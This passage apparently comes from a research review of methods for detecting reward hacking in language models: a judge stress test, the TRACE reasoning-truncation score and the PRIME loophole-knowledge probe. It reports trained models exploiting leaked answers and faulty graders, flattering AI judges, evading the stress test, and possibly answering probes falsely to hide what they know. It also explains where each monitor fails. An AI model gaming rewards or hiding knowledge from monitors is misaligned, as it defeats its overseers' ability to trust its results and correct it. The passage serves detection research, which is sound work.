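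The language-model results do include stress tests. Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models against two AI judges on four tasks, including summarising and answering questions, and had people label 1,200 cases. Their full system combines the stress test with a check for invalid reasoning and a tracker of the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. On all 1,200 cases, it had a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%. The headline figures of 74.2% and 78.6% match the results for one task with one judge. Removing the stress test lowered the *F1 score*, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are, from 0.734 to 0.694.

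The table shows the recall for different kinds of exploitation. Akter and colleagues constructed 150 cases of each of the last three kinds.

| Kind of exploitation | Stress test alone | Correlation tracker alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

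The stress test misses most flattery and falsehood because it uses the same judge to score the edited answer. Suppose a judge overrates an answer by 3 points, 1 for its bullet points and 2 for its flattery. Removing the bullet points lowers the score by 1 point, but the flattery still adds 2. The correlation tracker does better on these cases because it uses human judgements. It therefore needs a continuing supply of them, and it would miss flattery that the people making those judgements also liked.

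A team that suspects a particular cue can design a test for it. Meta's team could have deleted the farewells from its chatbot's answers and rescored them with the heart predictor. People would still have to decide whether a cue deserves credit, since headers, for example, sometimes make an answer more useful. In a further experiment, Akter and colleagues used new kinds of change, such as reordering sentences and shifting between formal and casual language, without adjusting the threshold. The F1 score fell only to 0.709, so detection didn't depend entirely on the original format changes. Detection was weaker against models trained to evade the stress test, with a precision of 65.9% and a recall of 68.7%.

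### Cutting the reasoning short

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can read it for signs of cheating, but the reasoning may look sound even when the answer came from a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) propose a method called TRACE that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. They assume that a shortcut takes less work than doing the task, so a model that uses one can earn the reward after very little reasoning.

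TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and forces it to answer immediately. On mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each point and averages their proxy rewards. It plots this average against the fraction of reasoning completed, and the area under the curve is the TRACE score. A model that earns the reward 90% of the time at every point scores 0.9. One that earns it 10% of the time for the first four fifths of its reasoning and every time after that scores 0.28 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1).

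The threshold for suspicion is the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning. At that stage the model is assumed not to cheat, and it mostly earns rewards on easy problems. If the trained model needs a smaller share of its reasoning on harder problems, it is probably using a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in the training of Qwen2.5 models. In one mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number. To find out which answers depended on a loophole, they put a wrong answer in the prompt or scored the response with a corrected program. In one example, the model's reasoning reached a mistaken intermediate result, then appeared to correct itself and gave the leaked answer. The model could already give that answer when forced to respond early.

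On a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. On programming problems, where the prompt contained a solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored under 0.1. When only part of the training data had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

The method can help find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. It identified the leaked problem numbers, but it failed to do so when they grouped the responses by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning.

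TRACE scores the early answers with the flawed proxy. An early answer of −5 earns the reward under the faulty scoring program, which exposes the shortcut. The proxy's error therefore helps detection, provided that exploiting it is easy, though it would be a serious problem if TRACE were measuring correctness.

Where that assumption fails, TRACE can miss exploitation or raise false alarms. A shortcut that requires a long calculation would produce a low score. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a large model reading the reasoning could catch leaked answers that required several steps of calculation, because the monitored model wrote those steps down. Each method could therefore catch some exploitation that the other misses. False alarms are likely on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess early, and with models that keep reasoning long after they have reached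 the answer. If the initial model already cheats, the threshold will be too high. TRACE also can't assess a response with no reasoning, and one small model in the programming experiments stopped writing any once it had found the loophole.

These experiments used short problems with the loophole in the prompt or the scoring program. An agent that has to search a computer for the answer, as in METR's tasks, might earn nothing early on because it hasn't found the answer yet. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to delay the shortcut, though they didn't test this.

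### Asking what the evaluator will accept

A model may learn how its evaluator can be fooled well before it often acts on that knowledge. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measure this knowledge directly and call it PRIME. They show the model a programming task and a finished program, then ask three questions:

- Does the program solve the task?
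- Will the evaluator accept it?
- If it would pass without solving the task, what makes that possible?

The second question matters most when its answer differs from the answer to the first. A model that labels a program wrong but predicts it will pass has detected a gap between the proxy and the target.

The model doesn't see the program's test results. Two other language models grade each of its replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs on which all three replies get at least a 4. These programs all pass the evaluator but fail the task. The set stays the same throughout training, so any change in the score comes from the model.

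Beigi and colleagues trained seven open models on programming problems. They used an incomplete set of tests, which had three known loopholes, to compute the reward, and a complete set as the target. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the tests in the incomplete set and less than 10% of those in the complete set.

In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became able to assess correctness at about step 27 of training, predict the evaluator's verdict at step 47 and identify loopholes at step 103. The PRIME score crossed 0.35 near step 124, and hacks first made up a sustained 25% of the model's programs near step 164, so the warning came about 40 steps early. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these results, though nearby thresholds also gave a warning.

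The PRIME score also gave information about future hacking that the current rate of hacking did not. When fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, the rate after 20 more steps was only 5% if the PRIME score was low, but 37% if it was high. Models that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had low PRIME scores reached only 25%.

An ordinary held-out measure might have given a warning just as early. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, so the PRIME score crossed its threshold only after the pass rate had begun to fall. PRIME's advantage is that a team needs the complete tests only once, to build the fixed set of programs, whereas tracking the pass rate requires running them on new programs throughout training.

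PRIME also measures a model's knowledge, not its behaviour. Beigi and colleagues took a copy of the model that was hacking 40% of the time and trained it on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that level the first time. A high score therefore reveals a risk that the model's behaviour no longer shows. But a team that took it as evidence of current hacking would be raising a false alarm, and a capable model might score highly just because it understands software tests.

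The measurement could share several errors with the proxy. The fixed set contains only known loopholes, and if the complete tests have a blind spot, programs that exploit it won't be in the set. The language models that grade the replies could share biases with each other, although they agreed on 94% of a sample and matched human labels on 92%. All the experiments involved programming, and Beigi and colleagues caution that the pattern may differ elsewhere.

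About a third of the loophole knowledge found by questioning the model did not appear in its ordinary reasoning. But the model could recognise the questions as a test and answer falsely to hide what it had learned. Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same knowledge in the model's internal activity before it began to reply, and found it slightly earlier in training than the questions did. However, they calibrated this method on the model's replies at step 200, so it would be unreliable if the model was already hiding its knowledge by then.
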